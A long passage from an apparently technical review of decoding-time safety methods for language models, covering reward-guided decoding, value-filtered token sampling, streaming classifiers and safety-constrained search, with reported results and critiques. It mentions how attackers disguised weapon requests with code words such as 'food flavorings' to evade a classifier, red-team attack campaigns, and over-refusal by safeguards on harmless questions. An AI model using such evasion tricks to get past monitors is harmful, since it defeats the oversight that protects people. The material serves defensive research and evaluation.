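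Mudgal and colleagues had the same difficulty with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. When the reward was the length of the response, token-level control gave more reward for the same KL divergence than several kinds of further training, but it gave little improvement on helpfulness and harmlessness. The rule evidently works when the value is easy to learn. When used to classify finished responses, their prefix scorers picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the weak classification to noisy training data, and they urge extreme caution in applying such techniques to safety.

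### Average endings and best endings

Rashid raises a different objection, that these scorers can favour the wrong prefix even with unlimited training. A prefix's PARGS score depends on which endings happen to appear in the preference data. A prefix that leads to the best response in the data can score poorly if it appears more often in losing responses.

Suppose the base model completes one prefix with a reward of 6 half the time and −6 otherwise, so the prefix's value, which is its expected reward, is 0. A second prefix always leads to a reward of 4. Controlled decoding favours the second prefix, although the best response begins with the first.

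Whether that is a mistake depends on what happens after the choice. If the base model writes the rest unaided, the second prefix is the better choice, especially when −6 stands for a dangerous answer. If the scorer keeps steering, it may avoid the bad ending. The exact formula for the tilted distribution accounts for this later steering by averaging exponentials. With β at 1, the first prefix gets a factor of about 202 and the second about 55. With β at 5, which makes the steering much weaker, the factors are 1.8 and 2.2, so the second prefix is favored.

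Rashid's alternative, FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best possible ending. Training alternates between fitting ordinary preference pairs and penalizing any difference between a prefix's score and the highest score available after one more token. The network scores every token in the vocabulary in a single pass, whereas ARGS runs the reward model once per candidate. On HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B, FaRMA's average reward was 1.80, compared with 1.63 for PARGS, 1.41 for ARGS, 1.24 for controlled decoding and 1.18 without guidance. The lead over PARGS is uncertain because the evaluation used 50 prompts and had standard errors of up to 0.18, and PARGS scored slightly higher on UltraFeedback.

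Scoring by the best ending is a questionable choice for safety because almost any opening has some safe ending. "Start with a chemical" could continue with careful instructions and a warning never to mix products, so its best ending may score as well as the best ending after "plunger". The two openings differ in how often the base model goes wrong afterwards, which a maximum does not measure.

### Rewards that add up over tokens

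Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the division into tokens into the reward model itself. Their scorer is a second language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward of a response is the sum of its log-probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

They train it on the usual pairs of complete responses, so that the preferred response gets the larger sum. To write, the software multiplies the two models' probabilities for each token, raising the scorer's to the power 1/β:

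$$\pi'(y_t \mid s) \propto \pi(y_t \mid s)\, \pi_r(y_t \mid s)^{1/\beta}$$

One pass through each model is enough for the whole vocabulary. The training data again contain only finished responses, which don't show how to divide a response's score among its tokens. But the scorer's probabilities must add up to one at every position, so it can't give every token before the last a reward of zero. If the scores of all finished responses were known, there would be only one way to divide them among the tokens.

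Xu and colleagues prove that any reward function is equivalent to a log-probability, differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so this form can in principle represent any reward. In practice, the preference data cover a tiny share of possible responses, and the network has to extrapolate to the rest. The token-by-token rule also only approximates the tilted distribution, because the scorer's probability for a prefix reflects all its possible endings, including ones the base model would almost never generate.

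Xu and colleagues trained a scorer on harmlessness judgements and found that it gave high rewards to words like "respect" and "kind" and low rewards to words like "ignore" and "cruel". These are easy cases because the words suggest harm or its absence, unlike "chemical" in the sink answer. They report that, in broader tests, GenARM matches direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training a model on preference pairs, and that a 7-billion-parameter scorer can guide a 70-billion-parameter model.

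A developer can combine a helpfulness scorer and a harmlessness scorer by giving each its own exponent, and change the balance without retraining. GenARM needs a separate scorer for each goal. *PARM* (2025) replaces them with a single adjustable scorer, and *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) simplifies it further by sharing all its parameters across the goals. On a task that trades helpfulness against harmlessness, *UniARM* reports an 18.5% improvement in hypervolume, which measures how good the available range of tradeoffs is. The improvement was 9.1% when a small scorer guided a larger model. Hypervolume is useful for comparing adjustable methods, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many harmful responses the scorer would prevent.

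### Using the ratio between two models

A pair of language models can also supply the signal without a separate reward model. Suppose one model has had safety or preference training and the other has not. A token that the first model finds much more probable than the second is presumably one that the training encouraged. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the reweighting rule becomes

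$$\pi'(v \mid s) \propto \pi(v \mid s) \left(\frac{\pi_{+}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{-}(v \mid s)}\right)^{w}$$

where $\pi_{+}$ is the model with the training and $\pi_{-}$ the model without it.

An early example, DExperts (2021), contrasted a model trained on non-toxic text with one trained on toxic text. SafeDecoding (2024) contrasted the original model with a copy fine-tuned for safety, but only for the first few tokens, where a model usually either refuses or begins to comply.

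If the base model is also $\pi_{-}$, a weight of 1 gives the trained model. A larger weight amplifies the changes from training. The pair can also steer a third model, so a small trained model and its untrained version can guide a larger one. This is called emulated fine-tuning.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2025) goes further and chooses the next token solely by the ratio of its probability after DPO to its probability before. DPO makes this ratio act as a reward, so no new training is necessary. Suppose DPO raised one token's probability from 0.60 to 0.65 and another's from 0.10 to 0.20. Greedy search would choose the first token, but alignment-aware decoding chooses the second because its probability doubled.

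Choosing tokens by this ratio alone produces nonsense. A word that the grammar requires has a high probability under both models, so its ratio is near one, while an absurd token that rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand has a ratio of ten and can win. Berdoz and colleagues therefore consider only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the trained model's top choice. In the example, the second token passes because its probability of 0.20 is above the cutoff of 0.065.

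They tested four Llama and Qwen models, and a reward model trained on far more preference data judged the outputs. On HH-RLHF, their method beat greedy decoding from the DPO model in 60% to 63% of comparisons, and beat best-of-two, which uses about the same compute, in 59% to 64%. On Nectar, a more general preference dataset, it beat greedy decoding in 84% to 99%.

The judge may partly explain the smaller gain on HH-RLHF, since it agreed with the human annotators on only 70% of pairs in that dataset. Those annotators also judged helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a 60% win rate could come from more helpful answers with no reduction in harm. Lin and Zhang's attack success rates are much more relevant to a developer concerned with safety.

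## Removing tokens predicted to lead to unsafe responses

Token filtering removes risky tokens from the possible next tokens, whereas reward-guided decoding only makes them less likely. After filtering, the software samples from the remaining tokens, whose probabilities relative to each other stay the same. The main difficulty is deciding which tokens to remove.

### Blocklists

The simplest filter is a fixed list of banned words. Before sampling each token, the software sets the probability of every listed token to zero and rescales the others to add up to one. This needs no scorer, and it works when the word itself is harmful, as with a slur.

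Most harmful responses don't depend on any particular word. The dangerous answer to the sink question only names ordinary household products. Einbinder and colleagues print a response, labelled unsafe, that explains how to open a town's fire hydrants. It mentions permission, a wrench and a fire drill, but contains no word that a developer would think to ban. Attackers can also replace incriminating words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier safety system at the AI company Anthropic in which users got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

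Blocklists also block safe text. A refusal to explain Molotov cocktails will probably name them, and a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners has to mention bleach.

### Filtering by the predicted ending

Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, forbids a token if the response would be too likely to end badly after it. It uses the value function V, here the chance of a safe ending if the base model writes the rest. With s for the prefix, v for a candidate token and c for the threshold, the rule is

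$$\pi_c(v \mid s) = \frac{\pi(v \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(s,v) \ge c\}}{Z_c(s)}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is one if the token passes and zero if it fails, and $Z_c(s)$ is the total probability of the tokens that pass. Of all the distributions that give failing tokens zero probability, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

In the sink example, "plunger" has a value of 0.95 and "chemical" 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, both tokens pass, and the base model's probabilities stay at 60% and 40%. With a threshold of 0.6, only "plunger" passes. Reweighting would change the probabilities in both cases.

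Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the software samples instead. It draws one token from the base model and estimates the value of the prefix with that token added. If the estimate is at least c, it keeps the token. Otherwise it draws more candidates, up to K in total (K = 40 in the main experiments), and takes the first that passes. Taking the first passing token gives the same probabilities as the formula. If all K candidates fail, the software takes the one with the highest estimate.

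That fallback means the threshold is not always enforced. The method never abstains, so the user gets a response even when every continuation looks bad. In most settings tested, fewer than 10% of responses used the fallback at any point, but about 70% did on HH-RLHF at the strictest setting.

A small three-layer network makes the estimates from the base model's hidden state, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the prefix. To train the network, Einbinder and colleagues sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled each finished response safe or unsafe, and the network learned to predict that label from every prefix of the response. If half of a prefix's continuations end safely, training pushes the prediction towards 0.5, which is the prefix's value.

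The network distinguished safe from unsafe responses on HH-RLHF about as well using the first quarter of each response as using the last. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) was 0.95 for the first quarter and 0.96 for the last. Much of the risk is probably apparent from the prompt.

### Three guarantees for an exact value function

Einbinder and colleagues prove three results on the assumption that V is exact and that some token always passes.

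The first result is that filtering never lowers the expected safety of a response. A prefix's value is the weighted average of its possible values one token later, so the value of "Start with a" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.77. Removing "chemical" raises the average to 0.95 because its value, 0.5, is below average. The proof applies this step repeatedly, working backwards from the end of the response.

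The second is a lower bound of c on the probability that any prefix the filtered model can reach will end safely. The definitions imply the stronger result that an exact filter with any threshold above zero would produce only safe responses, because the value after the last token is 0 for an unsafe response and 1 for a safe one. When a low threshold lets harmful responses through in practice, the causes are errors in the estimate and the use of the fallback.

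The third result limits unnecessary interventions. It bounds the share of the base model's safe responses in which the value drops below c at some point, so that the filter would step in for nothing:

$$\text{share of safe responses disturbed} \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

Here p is the chance that the base model answers the prompt safely, and the average runs over the prompts behind the safe responses.

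If a prompt has probability p = 0.9 of leading to a safe response, the odds of an unsafe ending start at 0.1 to 0.9, or one ninth. For the value, which is the current probability of a safe ending, to fall below 0.5, those odds must rise above 1, nine times their starting level. Among responses that end safely, the expected odds after the next token equal the current odds, whatever tokens came before. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property ever reaches nine times its starting value in at most one case in nine. A threshold of 0.5 therefore disturbs at most 11% of safe responses. With a threshold of c = 0.2, the odds would have to rise 36-fold, so the limit is about 2.8%.

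The average gives more weight to prompts that often get safe responses. If every prompt has some chance of a safe response, the average equals the overall share of unsafe responses divided by the overall share of safe ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the bound is 32% for a base model that is safe 76% of the time. For a base model that is safe half the time, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

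### Calibrating an estimated value

The third guarantee fails once an estimate replaces the true probability, because the fair-game property need not hold for estimates. If the network underestimates safety, its estimate can fall below c during any number of safe responses. Einbinder and colleagues report that the predicted chance of safety differs from the actual frequency by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. The training loss gives extra weight to unsafe responses because they are rare, which probably helps the network detect them but makes its outputs less accurate as probabilities.

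Calibrating the threshold c on held-out data restores the limit on unnecessary interventions. The developer chooses a tolerable rate of unnecessary intervention, α, and collects safe responses from the unfiltered base model. For each response, the software records the lowest estimated value at any position. The filter would have intervened exactly when that minimum is below c, so one pass over the data shows how many safe responses each possible threshold would affect. The developer then chooses the highest threshold that stays within the limit. For example, with 860 safe responses and α at 5%, the filter may intervene on at most 42 of them.

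The guarantee comes from conformal risk control, a general statistical method, and holds however inaccurate the estimate is. It applies on average over safe responses to prompts like those in the held-out set, but not to any particular prompt or to a deployment where users ask different things.

The calibration also doesn't limit harm. A network that guessed at random would pass it without making responses any safer. Safety improves only when better estimates allow a higher threshold for the same α.

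### Results

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three base models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B) with prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared it with ordinary decoding, ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS. CARDS also draws and rejects candidates, but it sometimes accepts one that scores below its target, which rises as the response gets longer. All the methods used the same value network.

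At similar levels of safety, the filter kept responses much closer to the base model's than the other methods did, partly because, by design, it leaves many responses unchanged while the other methods change every one. Its tradeoff between safety and helpfulness was similar to theirs and sometimes better, though it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The following figures show the results for different settings of α with K = 40.

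| Target α | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | BeaverTails: helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

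Without the filter, 84% of responses were harmless on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails. With a 5% limit on unnecessary interventions, the filter did not measurably improve safety on either dataset. With a 45% limit, the harmful share on HH-RLHF fell from 16% to 6.5%, but the filter changed 56% of all responses. At most 16 in every 100 responses were harmful without the filter, so roughly 40 of the 56 it changed were already safe, or about four for each harmful response avoided.

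The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the judge is instructed to count a refusal as unhelpful even when the user asks for help with a crime. Some of the fall therefore comes from the filter working as intended.

An unnecessary intervention can also make a response worse. In one example, the unfiltered model declined to explain Molotov cocktails and suggested safer projects. The filter rejected a harmless word in the middle of the refusal, and the new continuation began to describe how the device is built. In the fire hydrant example, the filter rejected "permission" and accepted "authorization", a near synonym, and the response went on to discourage the user instead of listing the steps. Small differences in wording can apparently lead these models to very different responses, and the value network only partly predicts which response will follow.

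A separate test added random noise to the value estimates and compared the filter with controlled decoding. The filter had the higher rate of harmless responses in 14 of 15 settings. Einbinder and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness. They also have a theoretical reason to expect it, since an error changes the filter's behaviour only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas every error changes the probabilities when tokens are reweighted, as in controlled decoding.

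The results support the weaker conclusion that the filter stayed safer than controlled decoding under noise, but it was not less sensitive to noise. Three of the 15 settings had no added noise, and the filter was already safer in all three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding noise with the same spread as the estimates themselves cut the filter's safety rate from 93.5% to 85.0%, while controlled decoding's rose from 79.5% to 82.5%. Controlled decoding also ran at a weight of only 0.2, which can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, so noise could have little effect on it.

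Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the training data, judged the harmlessness and helpfulness of the results, and served as one of the base models, which limits all these results. If it wrongly labels some kind of response as safe, the value network learns to allow that kind of response and the evaluation counts it as a success. Einbinder and colleagues checked the judge against their own labels and agreed with it on 256 of 280 examples, or 91.4%. This suggests the judge is usually right, but its error rate of about 9% is larger than the gaps between many of the settings.

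The experiments also leave out best-of-n and every other method that samples whole responses. Reject and resample would have been the most useful comparison because, like filtering, it leaves the first response unchanged if it passes. The value network's estimate at the last token could have scored the responses, with a threshold calibrated in the same way. The results therefore show that filtering is a good way to use a value network token by token, but not that developers should choose a token-level method over sampling whole responses.

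### Stopping a response partway

Some systems check a response as the model writes it and stop it when it turns harmful. They decide only whether to continue, so this is not search, which requires alternatives to choose from. A false alarm is worse for the user than it is under value filtering, because the user loses the rest of the answer instead of getting a differently worded one. The user may also have read some harmful text before the response stops.

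*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model itself as the detector. In the text used to train chat models, a fixed marker opens each assistant turn, and safety training teaches the models to refuse directly after it. This tendency to refuse mostly disappears once the response is under way, but Zhang and colleagues found that reinserting the marker in the middle of a harmful response restores the tendency.

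The first version needs no training. Every hundred tokens or so, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, inserts the marker and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user sees the refusal and the response ends. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and continues the response. The second version runs the model over the inserted marker and applies a linear classifier, called a probe, to the hidden state there, without generating any extra tokens. Probes at the marker were over 99.5% accurate on validation data and clearly outperformed probes at the last ordinary token of the response.

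To test both versions, Zhang and colleagues began the model's response with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer and checked whether the model would stop.

| Method (base model Gemma-2-9B) | Harmful responses stopped, range over four test sets | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% to 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Marker and short continuation | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Marker and linear probe | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |

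The first version depends on how well the base model learned to refuse, and it did worse on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training. The probe stayed near 100% on that model, so the hidden state evidently contains information about harm even when the model doesn't refuse. The probe needs access to hidden states, which some commercial interfaces don't provide.

These figures measure the detection of harmful text rather than its prevention. In the 500-token test, the harmful text had already been written. In the tests with adversarial prompts, the software checked the output every 25 tokens, and stopping it at any point counted as a successful defence.

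### Streaming classifiers at AI laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic give the most detailed account of such a system in commercial use. The system is meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the hidden states from all layers of the model at every token and averages its scores over recent tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger the next step. If the average passes a threshold, a second, larger classifier reads the whole exchange, including the user's prompt. A weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the system stops the response.

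Reading the prompt helps the classifier detect the disguises described earlier. For example, "food flavorings" seems harmless unless the classifier's input includes the instruction to use it as a code word.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without blocking any responses. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. In about 1,700 hours of paid attacks, participants found one serious weakness and no single technique that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results are stronger than any for token filtering because people were trying to break the system. However, they cover a narrow class of harm, and the refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals would have been mistakes.

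The probe's training shows how detection differs from search. Suppose two responses share a harmless opening, but only one becomes harmful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ordinary training would push the probe's output towards 0.5 throughout the opening. They treat this as a fault and change the loss so that the probe can classify the opening as harmless. For value-filtered decoding, however, 0.5 is correct, because the filter has to predict where the opening may lead.

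The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a similar choice in labelling training data for Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team. To find where a harmful response first becomes unsafe, the team generates several continuations from each prefix and looks for the point at which at least 85% end up unsafe or controversial. The share of such continuations directly estimates the value of the prefix. But a position counts only if a second model also judges the text so far to be unsafe, without guessing what comes next. This second condition removes most of the foresight that a search would need.

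Forecasts can also be used to stop a response early, as in *Predict, Don't React* (2026). Detectors could in principle steer generation too, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, building classifier signals into sampling. But a probe that reacts only once harm appears would give little guidance before then.

Google DeepMind has published less about outputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed safeguards now running in Gemini. The paper studies only prompts, leaving the model's responses to later work, and reports that the techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

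Evidence on streaming classifiers outside the large laboratories is often indirect. *Kelp* (2025) notes that researchers usually test them on finished text, some of it written by people or by older models. Such tests measure how well a classifier recognises harm, but not how much harm it would prevent while a current model is writing.

The developer determines what the user sees after a response is stopped. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a stopped response from Claude ends with a refusal code, and the developer's software can send the request to a different model. This redirects the user without searching over the first model's possible answers.

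Redirection makes false alarms less disruptive, but users still notice them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a conversation from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anthropic later rewrote the biology classifier's rules to allow more benign uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that the new version flags many fewer harmless biology requests.

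## Searching in beams and blocks under a safety constraint

If a system stops a harmful response partway, the user gets either an incomplete answer or one from another model. Beam search and block search instead use the base model to generate several continuations of the same prefix, check them for safety, and continue from those that pass.

### Beam search with a safety check

Ordinary beam search looks for probable text. It keeps k prefixes, called beams, and at each step extends every beam with its most probable next tokens. It then adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each extended text and keeps the k texts with the highest totals. With a safety check, the search tests the extended texts before ranking them and discards any that fail. If they all fail, it has to loosen the check, go back to an earlier step or stop.

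Researchers first constrained beam search to include particular words. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, trace the two main methods to 2017. Requiring particular words suits secure code generation, where a developer can insist that a program call a safe function, but most harmful text doesn't depend on particular words. Papay and Klinger also note that beam search compares prefixes only by what they already contain. In grid beam search, the faster and more popular of the two methods, this favours prefixes that use the easy required words first and leave the hard ones until last. They correct for this by adding an estimate of the remaining difficulty to each prefix's score, much as a value function would.

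In *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) compare the meaning of each candidate, rather than its words, with a stock of unsafe examples and reject any candidate that is too similar to one of them. If every candidate fails, their software goes back to the previous check. It checks less often while the text is unlike the examples, which cuts generation time by at least 24%. The method reduced average toxicity by 29.7% compared with the best earlier method. A developer can add a new rule by supplying examples, without any training. However, similarity is a crude test, because a warning never to mix two drain cleaners closely resembles advice to mix them.

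Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, build the scorer into the language model. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch, inserting a special warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages only. Their Safe Beam Search extends each beam and computes the probability that the tag would come next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability, then keeps the k most probable of the rest.

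The tags appear throughout an unsafe passage, including any harmless opening, so the tag's probability should partly predict whether a text will turn unsafe. That makes it more useful for search than a classifier trained to label such openings safe. The fixed cut is less sensible, because the software always keeps half the candidates and drops the rest, however many are safe.

Maini and colleagues tested how often attacks succeeded after they had further trained their models on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% for a model trained on raw web text and 8.4% for one with all their measures in place. Changes to the training text alone lowered it to 20.0%, so the tag and the search together account for only about 12 points of the reduction. Developers can't easily add the tag to an existing model, since about 30% of attacks succeeded when Maini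 and colleagues introduced it only in fine-tuning.

### Choosing one block at a time

Mudgal and colleagues proposed blockwise best-of-n as a variant of controlled decoding. In each round, the software samples n blocks that continue the current prefix, then adds the best one to the prefix. Under a safety constraint, it removes the blocks that fail the safety check before choosing the best. A beam version keeps several prefixes after each round instead of one.

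The scorer runs more often when blocks are shorter. For a 128-token response, the base model generates 128n tokens at any block length, but the scorer runs n times if the whole response is one block and 128n times if each token is its own block.

Searching over shorter blocks can make finding a safe response far more likely for the same amount of generated text. Suppose a response has four blocks, and each is safe with probability 0.3 whatever came before. A whole response is then safe 0.8% of the time, and a sample of 30 responses includes a safe one 22% of the time. Drawing 30 candidates for each block instead gives at least one safe candidate for every block in more than 99.9% of cases, although the scorer still has to identify it.

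This power also weakens a protection against bad scorers. Best-of-30 can make a response at most 30 times as likely as it is under the base model. With four blocks, each round can multiply the probability by up to 30, which raises the limit to 810,000 times. The upper bound on the KL divergence also grows with each round, from 2.4 nats for best-of-30 to 9.7 nats for four blocks.

The scorer also has to judge unfinished text, so it matters where the blocks end. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, end a block when the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen at the start of a new idea. Their method, CARDS, draws one segment at a time and accepts it with probability

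$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(r - \tau)/\beta}\right)$$

where r is the reward of the prefix with the segment added and τ is a threshold that rises as the response grows. A segment one point below the threshold has a 37% chance of acceptance when β is 1, and a 14% chance when β is 0.5. After a rejection, the base model writes another segment from the same place.

Li and colleagues found that rewards for text cut in this way correlated strongly with the rewards for the finished responses. But for responses longer than 128 tokens, *TreeBoN* (2024) reports little correlation between the reward for the first third and the reward for the whole, even when the cut fell at a natural break.

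CARDS raised rewards considerably but prevented few harmful responses. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 93% for LLaMA-7B and from 71% to 63% for Mistral-7B. Best-of-n lowered it to 95% and 67%. Poor coverage is a likely reason for the small drop with LLaMA-7B, since a model that complies with every harmful request probably generates few safe segments to choose from.

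Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) object in *STARS* that a model can be confident while writing something false or toxic, and a check triggered by uncertainty then comes late. STARS instead checks every 15 or 30 tokens, which also speeds up batches because all the requests reach the check together. But the quality results don't support the objection. On HH-RLHF, CARDS won or tied against ordinary sampling 64.5% of the time with LLaMA-7B and 69.8% with Mistral-7B, compared with 60.2% and 64.5% for STARS. In a separate test of batched generation, both methods won about 51% of comparisons, hardly better than no guidance.

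### A running safety budget

Blocks that are tolerable one at a time can add up to a harmful response. InferenceGuard, the method of Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, therefore gives each response a safety budget and subtracts the cost of each token from it:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C(s_t, y_t)}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

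Here z is the remaining budget, $s_t$ is the prefix, $y_t$ is the next token, and C is the token's cost according to a cost model. The starting budget d is 10 in the experiments. The discount factor γ is 0.999, which is close enough to 1 to ignore in a short example. A response that has used 7 of its 10 points has 3 left for the remaining tokens.

The search evaluates each prefix together with its remaining safety budget. A finished response gets its ordinary reward if any budget is left and a large fixed penalty if not, however helpful it is. The usual alternative, subtracting a multiple of the safety cost from the reward, lets helpfulness offset harm. It also pushes answers that are already safe to be even safer, at the expense of helpfulness.

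The software needs an early prediction of whether the budget will last, so Ji and colleagues trained a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the base model's internal state and the remaining budget as input. The critic predicts the final reward and whether any budget will be left at the end. To train it, they sampled five responses from the base model for each training prompt and recorded the outcomes.

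The search then runs as follows:

1. The base model extends the current beams into 128 candidate blocks of 32 tokens each.
2. The critic rates each candidate. If it predicts that the budget will run out, the candidate gets the penalty. Otherwise, its score is the predicted final reward.
3. If every candidate fails, the base model tries once more, and the software stops it from reusing the failed blocks' tokens in the same positions.
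4. The software keeps the best quarter of the candidates and repeats the process, up to 128 tokens.
5. It scores the finished responses with the actual reward and cost models and returns the best.

A simpler version leaves out the critic and applies the reward and cost models directly to the unfinished text.

Ji and colleagues tested both versions on PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. They adapted the rival methods for safety by adding either a weighted cost penalty or the same budget rule. The table shows the share of responses that stayed within budget and the average reward.

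| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200, weighted penalty | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best-of-200, budget rule | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, weighted penalty | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, budget rule | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
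| ARGS, weighted penalty | 75.8% | 3.21 | 81.0% | 2.26 |
| ARGS, cost model only | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

The ARGS rows show that a method can satisfy a budget without being useful. Most of ARGS's answers were very short, because costs accumulate as an answer gets longer and ending it early is the easiest way to stay within budget. Several printed examples break off in the middle of an incoherent sentence.

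On Beaver, most of the safety gain comes from the budget rule, which raises plain best-of-200 from 85.8% to 97.8% and leaves little room for InferenceGuard to improve on it. On Alpaca, where safe text is scarcer, InferenceGuard without its critic beats beam search under the same rule by 29 points. Ji and colleagues attribute beam search's unsafe answers to its failure to account for previous mistakes, so the second attempt after a failed round is probably important. The critic adds only three more points and slightly lowers the reward.

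### How far "almost surely safe" holds

Ji and colleagues prove that an idealised version of InferenceGuard, in which going over budget carries an infinite penalty, stays within budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. If an over-budget response had any chance of appearing, the average penalty would be infinite, so a policy with a finite average penalty has zero probability of going over budget.

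The proof is sound, but it applies only to an optimal policy, and only when some policy always stays within budget. The software uses a finite penalty, a limited number of samples and an imperfect critic. If both attempts at a block fail, it continues with the candidates it has and never abstains. On Alpaca, 9% of responses went over budget, which shows that the guarantee doesn't hold for the software.

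The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, so the remaining budget can never increase. The cost model from *Safe RLHF* gives safe text negative costs, and most of the average costs that Ji and colleagues report are below zero. For the assumption to hold, the software would have to treat negative costs as zero. Otherwise, enough harmless text could offset the cost of a harmful passage.

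A more basic limitation is that "safe" here means a total cost of at most 10 according to a learned model. The same cost model helped train the critic, guided the search and measured the result, so any harm it misses counts as safe. The 100% for Beaver shows that InferenceGuard is very good at keeping responses within the cost model's limit, but a separate judge would have to establish how many responses were harmless. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety measures) to future work.

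### Spending more of the search on the opening

The methods so far put roughly the same effort into every block. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaSearch, which varies the number of candidates from block to block. A response has four blocks of 32 tokens, and every schedule draws 120 candidate blocks in total, the same amount of text as 30 full responses. A uniform schedule draws 30 candidates for each block. A decay schedule draws more for the early blocks, for example 64, 32, 16 and 8, and a growth schedule reverses the order.

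For Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1 preferred the selected response to the model's ordinary one at the following rates. The decay and growth figures are each averages over three schedules.

| Method | HarmfulQA | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 75.4% | 68.7% |
| Growth | 85.4% | 72.0% |
| Uniform | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| Decay | 89.4% | 78.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from using blocks. The uniform schedule beats best-of-30 by 11.5 points on HarmfulQA and 7.3 on HH-RLHF. Decay adds about 2 more points, which is roughly the size of the sampling error with 300 prompts.

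The evidence on timing is stronger across all eight models. Over the two datasets, decay beat uniform in 12 of 16 comparisons, with one tie, and growth lost to uniform in 15 of 16. Neglecting the opening is clearly a mistake, though giving it extra samples helps only a little. GPT-4.1 judged only which response was more harmless, so these win rates don't measure lost helpfulness.

Quamar and colleagues attribute the pattern to the variance of the reward, which fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth. Extra samples help more when the candidates differ more. But this may have nothing to do with safety. Once most of a response is fixed, a new block changes less of the text, so the score usually changes less. Decay also tended to do best on movie reviews and maths problems.

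The decay schedule has its own drawback, which is that it draws over half its samples where the scorer predicts the outcome least well. The reward after the first block had a correlation of only 0.51 with the final reward, compared with 0.97 after the third.

Concentrating on the opening also makes sense for safety in particular, because earlier research found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses this finding to protect specialist models, such as medical or financial ones, that have lost their safety training in later fine-tuning.

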